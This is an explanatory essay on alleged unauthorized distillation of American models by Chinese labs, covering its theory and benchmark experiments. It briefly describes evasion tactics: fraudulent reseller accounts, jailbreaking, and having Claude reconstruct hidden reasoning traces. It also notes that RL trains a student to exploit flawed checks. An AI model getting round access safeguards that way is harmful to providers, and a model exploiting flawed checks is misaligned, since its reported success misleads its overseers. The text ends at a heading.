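# Distillation of American frontier models by Chinese AI labs, and what it does to the capability gap

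## What distillation is and what is alleged

Distillation is training one AI model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, one. Researchers call the model that supplies the outputs the teacher and the model that trains on them the student. Developers everywhere use the technique, and for years it drew little attention outside the field. Since January 2025, the United States and China have been in a dispute over it. American companies, chiefly OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude), say that Chinese labs covertly collect answers from American models on a very large scale, in violation of the rules of access, and train their own models on them. US agencies go further and say that distillation is central to China's progress in AI. Beijing calls the charge groundless. Some researchers accept that the collecting happens but doubt that it matters nearly as much as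 the accusers think.

### How developers build a model, and where another model's answers can enter

A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for every token that might come next. A token is a piece of text about three quarters of an English word long. The software writes by picking a token according to those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. Training adjusts the parameters in stages.

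Pretraining comes first and takes a great deal of computing power. The developer feeds the network trillions of tokens from the web, books and computer code, and keeps adjusting the parameters to give the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it makes a poor assistant. Other models' outputs can enter the training data even at this stage. The web now contains plenty of chatbot text, so anyone who collects web pages picks some up unintentionally. A developer can also have a model clean or rewrite raw documents before training on them. Nathan Lambert, who works on the open model Olmo 3, says in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that most distillation is this sort of data processing, which he calls "rather benign". The American complaints mostly concern what comes after pretraining.

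Post-training, the later stages of training, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers token by token. People can write the answers, or a stronger model can, in which case the student learns directly from the teacher. In a small academic project in 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a second OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Reuters describes the work in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. Post-training a complete model takes far more data. The SFT set for Olmo 3 contained 20 billion tokens, and Lambert thinks a lab could build a similar set from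 a rival's answers.

Collectors particularly want reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that recent models write before they answer, but American providers now hide or summarize these. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese lab DeepSeek got around this by giving Claude a finished answer and having it write out the reasoning that might have led there. This reconstruction may differ from what Claude originally wrote, but a student model can still train on it.

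In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model attempts a task, such as solving a maths problem or writing code that must pass a test, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. The attempts have to come from the model being trained. Researchers call such text on-policy data, and call text from another model or a person off-policy. Generating the attempts takes most of the computing power in RL, and Lambert points out that a lab cannot replace them with another model's text. This is his main reason for thinking that distillation matters less than it once did.

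A teacher can still write the tasks and grade the student's attempts. Anthropic says that DeepSeek used Claude to score answers against a rubric. A teacher can also supply the worked examples for the cold start, a small training stage that gives a model enough skill to succeed occasionally. If a model never succeeds, RL has no successes to reward, so a few thousand good examples at this stage could help far more than their number suggests, though only experiments can show how much more.

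This usage is looser than the word's original meaning. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean used "distillation" in 2015 for a method in which the student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give "Canberra" 90 per cent and "Sydney" 8, and the student would train on both figures. A customer's software reaches an American lab's model through an API, an interface that takes requests and returns answers, and would receive only the word "Canberra". Lambert notes that these APIs do not expose what the original method needs. The Chinese labs are therefore accused of collecting a stronger model's text and training on it, which is closer to what engineers call training on synthetic data.

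### Three practices under one name

Labs routinely distil their own models, using a large, expensive model to train a smaller one that costs less to run. This is uncontroversial. Because the company owns both models, it can use the larger model's full output probabilities and unedited reasoning traces. Lambert believes this largely explains why Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was for a time ahead of the larger Opus.

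Developers also distil other people's models with permission. Most often these are open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight. Anyone who downloads one can run it continuously and read its full reasoning traces, usually under a licence that lets others build on the results. The US government approves of distillation with permission. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, wrote in July 2026 that legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation, in a post that Axios quoted in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

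Unauthorized distillation is distillation that breaks the provider's terms or its rules of access. The student model may be trained in the same way as in permitted cases, but the developer obtained the data in a way the provider prohibits. The companies complain of several breaches at once. Some are breaches of contract. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training a competing system without permission. Others are breaches of regional limits, since Anthropic sells no commercial access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The most serious complaint is deception. Anthropic describes networks of fraudulent accounts, run by resellers who relay requests and hide who sent them. US agencies call these resellers "transfer stations", the name used in the Chinese trade.

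Distillation is not in itself illegal, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The contract rule against it predates the dispute over Chinese labs. Lambert recalls that American academics and builders of open models worried a good deal about such clauses in 2022 and 2023, but that no provider ever acted against the smaller ones.

The accusers, including Anthropic and Google, call these campaigns "attacks", a term from computer security that suggests a break-in. The collector sends the model requests, as any customer does, and keeps the answers, without taking the model's parameters. Some requests try to get around the model's restrictions (jailbreaking), but Anthropic concedes that a typical one "may seem benign on its own". The company recognizes a campaign by its volume and repetition, when tens of thousands of variations on one narrow prompt arrive from hundreds of coordinated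 accounts. China's Commerce Ministry objects to the word "attack". *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that the ministry's spokesperson accused Washington of smearing a practice that the whole industry shares.

The line between permitted and unauthorized distillation is not always clear in the official documents either. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) lists GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot AI, a Beijing lab, allegedly distilled. OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download.

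### The dispute so far

The public dispute began with DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025 that competed with OpenAI's o1 at what DeepSeek described as a fraction of the cost. On 29 January, OpenAI said it was reviewing indications that DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025). David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, went further, saying that OpenAI had evidence, according to Nolan's *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (2025).

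Fuller disclosures followed in February 2026. On February 12, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that Chinese developers had moved beyond extracting reasoning traces to running multi-stage pipelines that combined synthetic data, large-scale cleaning and a form of preference training. It said they reached its models through unauthorized resellers. The same day, Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that aimed to reproduce its Gemini model's reasoning in languages other than English. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* covers both documents. On February 23, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer) with Claude.

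Computer Weekly also noted that the accusers built their own models on other people's work, often without asking, and that Anthropic had agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. This affects whether the accusers are entitled to complain, but not how much distillation helps.

The White House took up the accusation on 23 April 2026, when Kratsios sent federal agencies a memorandum on "adversarial distillation". He blamed foreign entities based principally in China but named no company (Defense One, 2026). He also conceded that the copying does not reproduce the full capabilities of the American originals (Washington Examiner, *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026). Later American statements tend to omit this concession. By July the administration had accused Moonshot by name of copying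 Anthropic's Fable model.

The broadest allegation came on 8 September in a joint advisory from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

China answered the next day. Its Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and a double standard, and its Foreign Ministry credited the country's progress to self-reliance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The second of the Commerce Ministry's defences, that everyone distils, is consistent with the labs having done much of what the agencies describe. Chinese officials had been a little more flexible in private. At a meeting in Chengdu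 in July, they told American counterparts that they were open to acting where conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they committed to nothing, a US official told Reuters. The labs have said very little. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are 'groundless'* reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the advisory to AFP.

### From collected answers to a shorter lag

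The NSA, CISA and FBI claim that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese labs' development strategy, and a US official told Reuters that it is the main reason the gap has narrowed. The opposing view is that distillation is a useful shortcut, one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data, and does not drive the labs' progress. Lambert argued this in February 2026, and two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters the same that November.

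The agencies infer that the campaigns played a central role from their scale and sophistication, but these are a long way from showing it. Distillation can explain a narrower gap only if Chinese labs collected the outputs, used them in training, got more capable models than they would otherwise have had, and shortened the lag as a result. The lag is the time between an American model reaching some level of capability and a Chinese model reaching it.

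The best evidence about the collection of model outputs is in the providers' own records of internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata. Anthropic says it used such metadata to identify particular researchers at DeepSeek. Outsiders cannot inspect these records, so they largely have to trust the companies' interpretation of them.

The logs also don't record what happens to an answer after it leaves the server, so they can't establish on their own that it was used in training. A lab's staff may want Claude for ordinary work. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, for its own software development as well as distilling from Anthropic's models. Resellers also mix a lab's requests with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic has partial evidence of use in training in MiniMax's case, where the timing of the traffic matched the company's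 public product plans. Independent evidence has to come from traces that a teacher model leaves in a released model, or from what Chinese developers write in papers, patents and job notices.

Researchers can test directly whether a teacher's outputs raise a student's capability by training the same student with and without them. Lambert mentions many cases in which a particular teacher's outputs unexpectedly made the student worse. A student trained on Claude's answers will probably beat one that gets no further training, but a lab without Claude would have trained on other data, so the fair test is to compare Claude's answers with that data.

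The effect on the lag is the hardest to establish, because it is the difference between the actual lag and what the lag would have been without unauthorized distillation. If a lab trails by seven months and would otherwise have trailed by ten (the figures are invented), distillation has shortened the lag by three months. Benchmarks can give an estimate of the actual lag, but nobody can observe the hypothetical one, so people estimate it from expert judgment or from what happens when providers cut off access. In November 2026, Reuters reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) that Z.AI's next flagship model was late, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. This is the right kind of evidence, but the claim about safeguards rests on one unnamed person, and a new US chip rule was threatening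 to delay the same model further.

L₀ also depends on what "without" means. A lab that loses access to Claude can still distil open-weight models or its own earlier ones, so it would lose less time than a lab with no teacher at all. The strong claim is much easier to defend if "without" means having no teacher, but a block on access would still leave labs with these other models to distil.

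## Theory: what a model's answers can teach another model

Distillation began as a way to shrink models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to get the accuracy of a very large network, or of many networks averaged together, from one small enough to serve to the public. Their method shows what a lab gives up when it has only the teacher model's text.

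### Matching probabilities and matching text

A network computes a score z for each possible answer and turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax. Hinton and colleagues used a version with an adjustable number, the temperature τ:

pₖ(τ) = exp(zₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1 this is the ordinary softmax. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely answers count for more in training. In the example of Australia's capital, where "Canberra" has 90 per cent, "Sydney" 8 and "Melbourne" 2, a temperature of 2 changes the figures to about 69, 21 and 10.

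The student trains on a weighted average of two penalties. Write p for the teacher's probabilities, q for the student's and y for the correct answer. The loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is then

L = (1 − α) · [−log q(y)] + α · τ² · [−Σₖ pₖ(τ) log qₖ(τ)]

The left-hand bracket is zero when the student gives the correct answer a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The right-hand bracket is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The number α sets the balance between the two brackets, and Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results with most of the weight on the right-hand one. The factor τ² keeps that balance roughly steady when the temperature changes.

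The small probabilities matter because they show which things the teacher treats as similar. Hinton and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits. A small network trained in the ordinary way made 146 errors on the test images. When it was also trained to match the softened probabilities of a larger network, it made 74, close to the larger network's 67. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single parameter, the student still recognized 98.6 per cent of the test 3s. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities that the teacher gave to "3" for images of other digits.

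Without the probabilities, which an API withholds, what remains is ordinary next-token training, with the teacher's text y₁, y₂ and so on as the text to reproduce after a request x:

L(text) = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Developers already use this loss function in pretraining and SFT, so a lab needs no special software to distil from an API. The table continues the Australian example at τ = 1 and shows what information is lost in a single update. Each "push" is the target minus the student's current probability, and training moves the student's scores in proportion to it.

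| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's probability | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Student's probability | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Push from the full probabilities | +0.30 | −0.22 | −0.08 |
| Push when the teacher's text reads "Canberra" | +0.40 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
| Push when the teacher's text reads "Sydney" | −0.60 | +0.70 | −0.10 |

A single sampled answer pushes the student too far or, about one time in ten, in the wrong direction. But if a lab asks the question many times, the pushes average out to exactly those in the third row. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) notes that this holds for whole passages too, because the loss for matching the teacher's distribution over complete texts equals the average text loss over the teacher's own outputs. So sampled text trains the student toward the same target as the full probabilities, but with more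 noise, which a lab can reduce by buying more text.

Some of the information in a teacher's probabilities would take an impractical amount of text to recover. In the digit experiments, a teacher might give a particular 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3. A developer with access to the probabilities can read that number directly, while one who has only samples would need about a million of them to see a 3 once. Even so, text has turned out to be a surprisingly good substitute. Kim and Rush trained small translation networks on the single best translation their teacher could find for each sentence. For German, that translation had on average only 1.3 per cent of the teacher's probability, yet the student did better than one trained to match the teacher's probabilities word by word. On Thai, the two did about equally well. These were small networks doing one narrow task, but *Distribution-Aligned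 Sequence Distillation for Superior Long-CoT Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on distilling long reasoning, traces the current practice of fine-tuning on teacher-written reasoning back to this work.

Hiding a model's reasoning hinders a student more than hiding its probabilities. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the training loss for a reasoning model into two weighted parts, one for the reasoning trace and one for the final answer. If the provider hides the trace, only the answer part is left, and the student has to learn to get from question to answer without seeing the steps that made the answer likely. More sampling doesn't help, because every sample lacks the trace. The reconstructions that DeepSeek allegedly requested from Claude are explanations written after the fact. Fang and colleagues warn that even genuine traces are noisy and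 wordy, and that a student trained to copy them exactly may learn the style more than the reasoning.

### Four uses of an API teacher

In the most familiar use, the teacher writes worked answers for supervised fine-tuning. The student learns from every token, so a 5,000-token answer provides 5,000 training targets. The answers show the student what a good response looks like for the kinds of request the lab thought to send. They are off-policy data, meaning that the student didn't generate them, and this causes most of the limits discussed below.

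Reasoning traces for the cold start need only make the student succeed sometimes, because RL can then improve it further. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model solves a certain kind of problem once in 10,000 attempts, and the lab lets it make 16 independent attempts at each problem. The chance of at least one success is about 0.16 per cent, and nearly all the computing power spent on generating attempts is wasted. If a few thousand worked traces raise the success rate to 5 per cent, that chance rises to 56 per cent. But the effect is easy to overstate, because traces from any source that makes the student succeed sometimes will do, including an open-weight model. DeepSeek even trained one version of R1 by RL straight from a pretrained model, without worked examples, though the result was rougher.

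A teacher's grades can serve as the reward in RL, which is useful for work that no program can check, such as an essay or legal advice. A score holds far less information than a written answer, but it applies to the student's own text, including its mistakes. However, RL requires many scores. A small run with 10,000 tasks and 16 attempts at each would need 160,000 for a single pass, slightly more than the roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek for all purposes. Lambert, in Interconnects, thinks it extremely unlikely that DeepSeek ran RL directly on Claude's grades, given how widely it had spread its access. A lab could instead collect a limited number of grades, train a grading model on them, and run that model as often as it liked.

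Finally, the teacher can write the tasks themselves, such as a programming problem with its tests, or a simulated website on which the student has to place an order. The student attempts the task, and ordinary software checks whether it succeeded. The teacher doesn't have to be able to solve the task reliably, as long as the check is sound. If the check is flawed, RL will train the student to exploit the flaw. A lab can reuse one good task for thousands of attempts, so it may need relatively few exchanges with the teacher, and a provider that looks for distillation campaigns by their volume could easily miss this kind.

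### Errors that compound

Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers is a form of imitation learning, which is also used to train robots and game-playing programs to copy an expert. Researchers in that field have long known that plain imitation has a weakness. The student learns each step by continuing from the teacher's earlier steps, but in use it has to continue from its own. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes the same problem in language models. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it drifts further and further from anything it saw in training.

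Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a bound on the damage:

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

J is the expected total cost of a task with T steps, where each step costs at most 1. ε is the chance that the student departs from the teacher at a given step, measured in the situations the teacher's own actions lead to. If each mistake affected only the step where it happened, the extra cost would be at most T times ε. T is squared because one early mistake can raise the cost of every step after it.

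Keeping track of a switch that someone has left on or off is about the simplest case. Once the student gets the state wrong, it stays wrong at every later step until a second slip happens to cancel the first. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, quote an exact formula that fits this case:

expected mistakes = T/2 − [1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1)] / (4ε) + 1/2

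If a student model makes a mistake 1 per cent of the time, the formula gives about half a mistake over 10 steps and about 29 over 100. If errors didn't spread, the figures would be 0.1 and 1. Making the task ten times as long therefore produces more than fifty times as many mistakes. This matters because much of what Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly collected from Claude was agentic coding and tool use, in which a model may take hundreds of steps, each depending on the ones before.

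That bound describes the worst case, however, and more recent theory is more favourable to imitation. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses imitation with the logarithmic loss, which is used to train language models. It proves that the number of demonstrations a student needs does not have to grow with the length of the task, if the total reward stays within a fixed range (as when a task simply passes or fails) and the set of possible students isn't too complex. In the paper's experiments on language generation, length made little difference, although the results were less clean than for simulated walking and Atari games. The main results assume that the student can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly. A small student cannot do this when copying a much larger teacher, so errors probably compound more for weak students than for strong ones. A student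 can also limit the damage by noticing its mistakes and recovering, and reasoning traces in which the teacher corrects itself provide some examples of this.

The standard remedy is to let the student act, then train it on what the teacher would have done in the same situations. In each round of DAgger, the version by Ross and colleagues, the student attempts the task, the expert labels every situation the student reached, and the student retrains on everything collected so far. The equivalent for language models is on-policy distillation. According to PSRL's *On-Policy Distillation*, the student writes a text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for the next token at each point in that text. Alibaba's Qwen3, Xiaomi's MiMo and Z.AI's GLM-5 all use the method in post-training, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026).

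Those labs almost certainly use teachers they can run themselves. The method needs the probabilities a teacher assigns to text it didn't write, and according to Lambert, American APIs reveal less than that. A lab can use an API for a clumsier version, in which it sends the student's half-finished attempt and asks the teacher to continue it. But each correction takes a separate API request, and the lab has to keep buying new corrections as the student changes.

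### What answers cannot carry

RL needs the student's own attempts because it works by making the student's successful choices more probable, and a teacher's solution contains hardly any choices the student would have made. Suppose the two models agree closely, and the student gives each token of a 1,000-token solution nine-tenths of the probability that the teacher gave it. Over the whole solution, the ratio is 0.9 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 10⁴⁶. The usual statistical correction for learning from someone else's attempts multiplies by this ratio, which gives the solution almost no weight. A lab can train on the solution without the correction, but that is imitation rather than RL. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research institute Epoch AI, accordingly predicts that labs short of computing power will need their own RL runs and task environments, however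 much they distil.

The student also has to be large enough to learn what the teacher's answers can teach it. DeepSeek trained several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on R1's output. On AIME, a set of competition maths problems, R1 scored 79.8 per cent. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6, the one with 7 billion 55.5 and the one with 1.5 billion 28.9, according to Epoch AI's table. Epoch AI says these students had access to R1's full probabilities, but Fang and colleagues describe training on R1's written output, which fits better with the fixed set of 800,000 examples that Epoch AI counts. If the students did learn from text alone, the scores show how far text can take a student and how quickly the benefit shrinks in smaller models. A developer can reduce this problem by distilling in stages through models of intermediate size, though errors may pass from one model to the next.

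Size is unlikely to be the main obstacle for the leading Chinese models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3* (Taboga, 2026). But a large student may still lack knowledge. Models learn most of their facts in pretraining, from trillions of tokens, and a few billion tokens of answers can't replace that. The answers also cover only the questions that someone asked. A student that has learned how Claude approaches a chemistry problem will still fail if it doesn't know the chemistry. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it treats as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that need a lot of recall.

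An answer from Claude doesn't reveal the layout of the network behind it, the mixture of data it trained on, or the software that keeps thousands of chips working together. A lab can ask Claude for advice on these, but it will get general engineering help, not Anthropic's design. The lab has to build or find them itself before it has a student model worth training. So a strong student is partly evidence of the lab's own work, even if the lab distilled heavily.

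### Can a student pass its teacher?

People who discount Chinese progress sometimes argue that a lab that relies on distillation can never take the lead, because a copy can't be better than the original. This is roughly right for pure imitation of a single teacher. The loss is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's, so training penalizes every difference, even where the student was right and the teacher wrong. A student may still beat its teacher on some benchmark by luck, or because it was already better at something the new training doesn't affect, but the method itself doesn't push it past the teacher.

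The argument fails once training draws on any source of information besides the teacher, and in practice it nearly always does. The cheapest way to add information is to filter the teacher's answers. Suppose a teacher solves 60 per cent of a set of programming problems at the first try. A lab asks for four solutions to each problem, runs tests on them, and keeps only those that pass. If the tries were independent, the lab would end up with a correct solution to 97 per cent of the problems. Real models tend to repeat their failures, so the true figure would be lower. The student then trains on better work than the teacher usually produces, because the tests add information about which solutions are correct.

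A student trained on several teachers can outperform a typical one of them. In a speech-recognition experiment, Hinton and colleagues trained ten networks of the same design and averaged their predictions. A single network trained in the ordinary way classified 58.9 per cent of the sound frames correctly, while the average of the ten reached 61.1 per cent. A student of the same size as a single network, trained on that average, reached 60.8 per cent. A lab that trains a student on coding answers from one company's model and maths answers from another's may likewise get a model that is better overall than either teacher, without beating the best teacher at any one task.

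Where a task has a reliable check, RL after distillation removes the ceiling set by the teacher. The reward depends on whether the code runs or the proof is valid, so the student gets the same reward for a solution the teacher would never have found. How much the student improves after distillation depends on its tasks, its computing power and the lab's skill. There is also some evidence that a student can learn from a teacher weaker than itself. Fang and colleagues review experiments in which strong models improved when trained on labels from much weaker ones, apparently because the labels drew out abilities the strong models already had.

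Lambert says that claiming distillation would keep Chinese models behind forever is like claiming that Claude Sonnet could never beat Claude Opus, when at one point Sonnet did. The example refutes the general claim that a distilled model can never beat its teacher, but it is weaker evidence about Chinese labs than he suggests, because Anthropic had full access to Opus.

A better reason why distillation makes it hard to lead is the delay it involves. A lab can only learn from a model it has access to, and by the time it has collected the answers, trained on them and released the result, the provider has moved on to newer models. If this process takes four months, a lab that gets a particular skill only from distillation will be at least four months behind on that skill, even if it copies perfectly. A provider can lengthen the delay by keeping its best model for internal use or for selected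 customers. A lab can still take the lead through its own research.

### When a shortcut narrows a gap

According to Epoch AI, a technique that makes labs more efficient narrows the gap between them only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both benefit equally, a lab with a tenth of the leader's computing power still has a tenth of its effective computing power, even if both have become much more efficient.

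Epoch AI applies this to three ways a lab short of computing power might keep up. It might invent better algorithms, but its richer rivals can run more experiments and pay for more of the best researchers. It might copy its rivals' published or leaked ideas, but they can copy its ideas too, and Chinese labs publish a great deal. Distillation is the most promising of the three because the follower can learn from a stronger model, which the leader by definition doesn't have.

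Leaders also distil their own models, sometimes including unreleased ones, which further reduces the advantage a follower gets from distillation. Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's computing power, and distillation triples what the follower gets from each chip. The effective gap falls from 10 to 3.3 if the leader gains nothing from distillation, but only to 6.7 if distillation doubles what the leader gets from each chip.

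Converting these ratios into months requires a further assumption. If the leader's effective computing power grew tenfold each year, a gap of 10 would correspond to a lag of 12 months, a gap of 3.3 to about 6 months, and a gap of 6.7 to about 10 months. All these figures are invented except the starting ratio, which is conservative because Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows such a gap several-fold without closing it, but calls this guess weak.

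By this arithmetic, distillation shortens the lag only once. A follower that triples its efficiency gains some months on the leader, and then the two advance at the same pace. To keep those months, the follower has to distil again from each new generation of teachers, so the benefit lasts only as long as its access to them. The benefit also shrinks as the follower catches up, since a student has less to learn from a teacher that is only slightly ahead.

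## Controlled experiments: what students gained

### Early copies of ChatGPT

In early 2023, several groups fine-tuned small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that the results were almost as good as ChatGPT. The makers of Vicuna, one of these models, put its quality at 90 per cent of ChatGPT's. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested such claims in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training their own imitation models.

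The researchers trained three student models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and Meta's LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output. Most of this came from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the students' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. The workers judged about 70 per cent of the students' answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's.

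However, the students' benchmark scores on exam questions, short programming problems and factual questions stayed flat or fell, and more data of the same kind didn't help. The students had mainly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA did the same 13 per cent of the time, the most heavily trained student 81 per cent, and ChatGPT itself, when asked again, 83 per cent. The students also sounded as confident as ChatGPT, and crowd workers without expert knowledge could easily miss their errors. GPT-4 gave ratings similar to the crowd workers' when the researchers tried it as a judge.

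Narrower training worked much better. The researchers had ChatGPT write 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test of facts found in Wikipedia, and trained new student models on those alone.

| Score on Natural Questions | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17 | 20 |
| After broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After 6,000 targeted examples | 22 | 27 |
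| ChatGPT | 31 | 31 |

The larger student closed 7 points of its 11-point gap with ChatGPT. The 6,000 training answers can hardly have contained many of the facts in the test, so the training more likely taught the student to give short, direct answers from what it had already learned in pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues take this view of fine-tuning in general, and found that moving to a larger base model helped far more than adding ChatGPT data.

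Their result is real, but it is a weak guide to what Chinese labs can do now. The conversations contained finished answers but not the long reasoning traces that later models write. The data set was less than 1 per cent the size of the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) set for Olmo 3. The researchers used only SFT, and noted that a lab might do better by having the teacher give feedback for reinforcement learning.

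### A thousand reasoning traces

Two years later, a much smaller dataset produced a much larger gain because it consisted of reasoning traces. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as the teacher, whose API still returned the reasoning trace along with the answer. The student was Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

The researchers collected traces for 59,029 questions, mostly in maths and science, and cut them down to 1,000. They dropped most of the questions that either of two Qwen models could already solve, then chose from the rest across 50 subjects, favouring those with long traces. Training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. The student's score on AIME 2024 rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent, compared with the teacher's 60.0. On MATH-500, an easier set of competition problems, it rose from 84.0 to 92.6.

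This worked surprisingly well given that only 53.6 per cent of the 1,000 traces ended in a correct answer, so the student can't have been learning mainly from correct solutions. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student could already reason, because its pretraining data contained a large amount of worked reasoning, and that the traces merely activated this ability. One of their techniques fits this explanation. Whenever the trained student was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the ending and added the word "Wait", after which it often found its own mistake. Doing this repeatedly raised the AIME 2024 score by 6.7 points to 56.7 without further training, though the test has only 30 problems, so the gain amounts to two problems.

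Training on more traces added little. In one comparison, a student trained on all 59,000 scored 53.3 and one trained on 1,000 scored 50.0, but the uncertainty on that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The choice of traces seemed to matter more, as a student trained on 1,000 picked at random scored only 36.7. If the activation theory is right, a lab needs so few examples that a provider can't prevent this effect by stopping large-scale collection. But the traces would also add little to what the lab's model knows.

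The benefit also depends on the task. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 10,000 answers from a larger Qwen model. The student scored 67.8 on MATH-500 when the answers included the working and 31.4 when they didn't, but its coding was no worse without the working. A finished program already contains most of the steps a student needs to learn from.

### Distillation against reinforcement learning

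A lab without a teacher could still use RL, so DeepSeek compared distillation with RL on models of the same size. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on 800,000 examples generated by R1. DeepSeek trained a second copy without a teacher, using more than 10,000 steps of RL on maths, coding and science problems. The table also includes several other models of that size from the comparison by Muennighoff and colleagues. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

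| Model | Additional training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 26.7 | 49.0 |
| Sky-T1 | 17,000 examples from Alibaba's QwQ | 43.3 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | RL without a teacher | 47.0 | 55.0 |
| s1, without added "Wait" | 1,000 examples from Gemini | 50.0 | 56.6 |
| Bespoke-32B | 17,000 examples from R1 | 63.3 | 58.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 800,000 examples from R1 | 72.6 | 62.1 |

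The distilled copy beat the RL copy by 25.6 points on AIME and by 17 on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems. DeepSeek trained the distilled copy with supervised fine-tuning only, so it learned from R1's text alone, as a model trained by an API customer would. DeepSeek expected that adding RL would improve it further.

The two best students in the table had a Chinese open-weight teacher. Muennighoff and colleagues also improved s1 by using traces from R1. So by early 2025, a developer who wanted to teach a mid-sized model to reason didn't need an American teacher. These results don't show whether R1 itself benefited from OpenAI's models.

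The comparison leaves out the cost of training R1. That would be unfair when comparing two complete ways to build a model, but it matches the position of a lab that can query someone else's. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that if a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary pretraining up to some amount of computing power, which grows with the size of the student. If the developer has to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training is the better choice. The saving therefore comes largely from someone else having paid for the teacher. However, their study concerns pretraining, and most of the alleged campaigns supplied data for post-training.

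### R1-Zero and the value of a cold start

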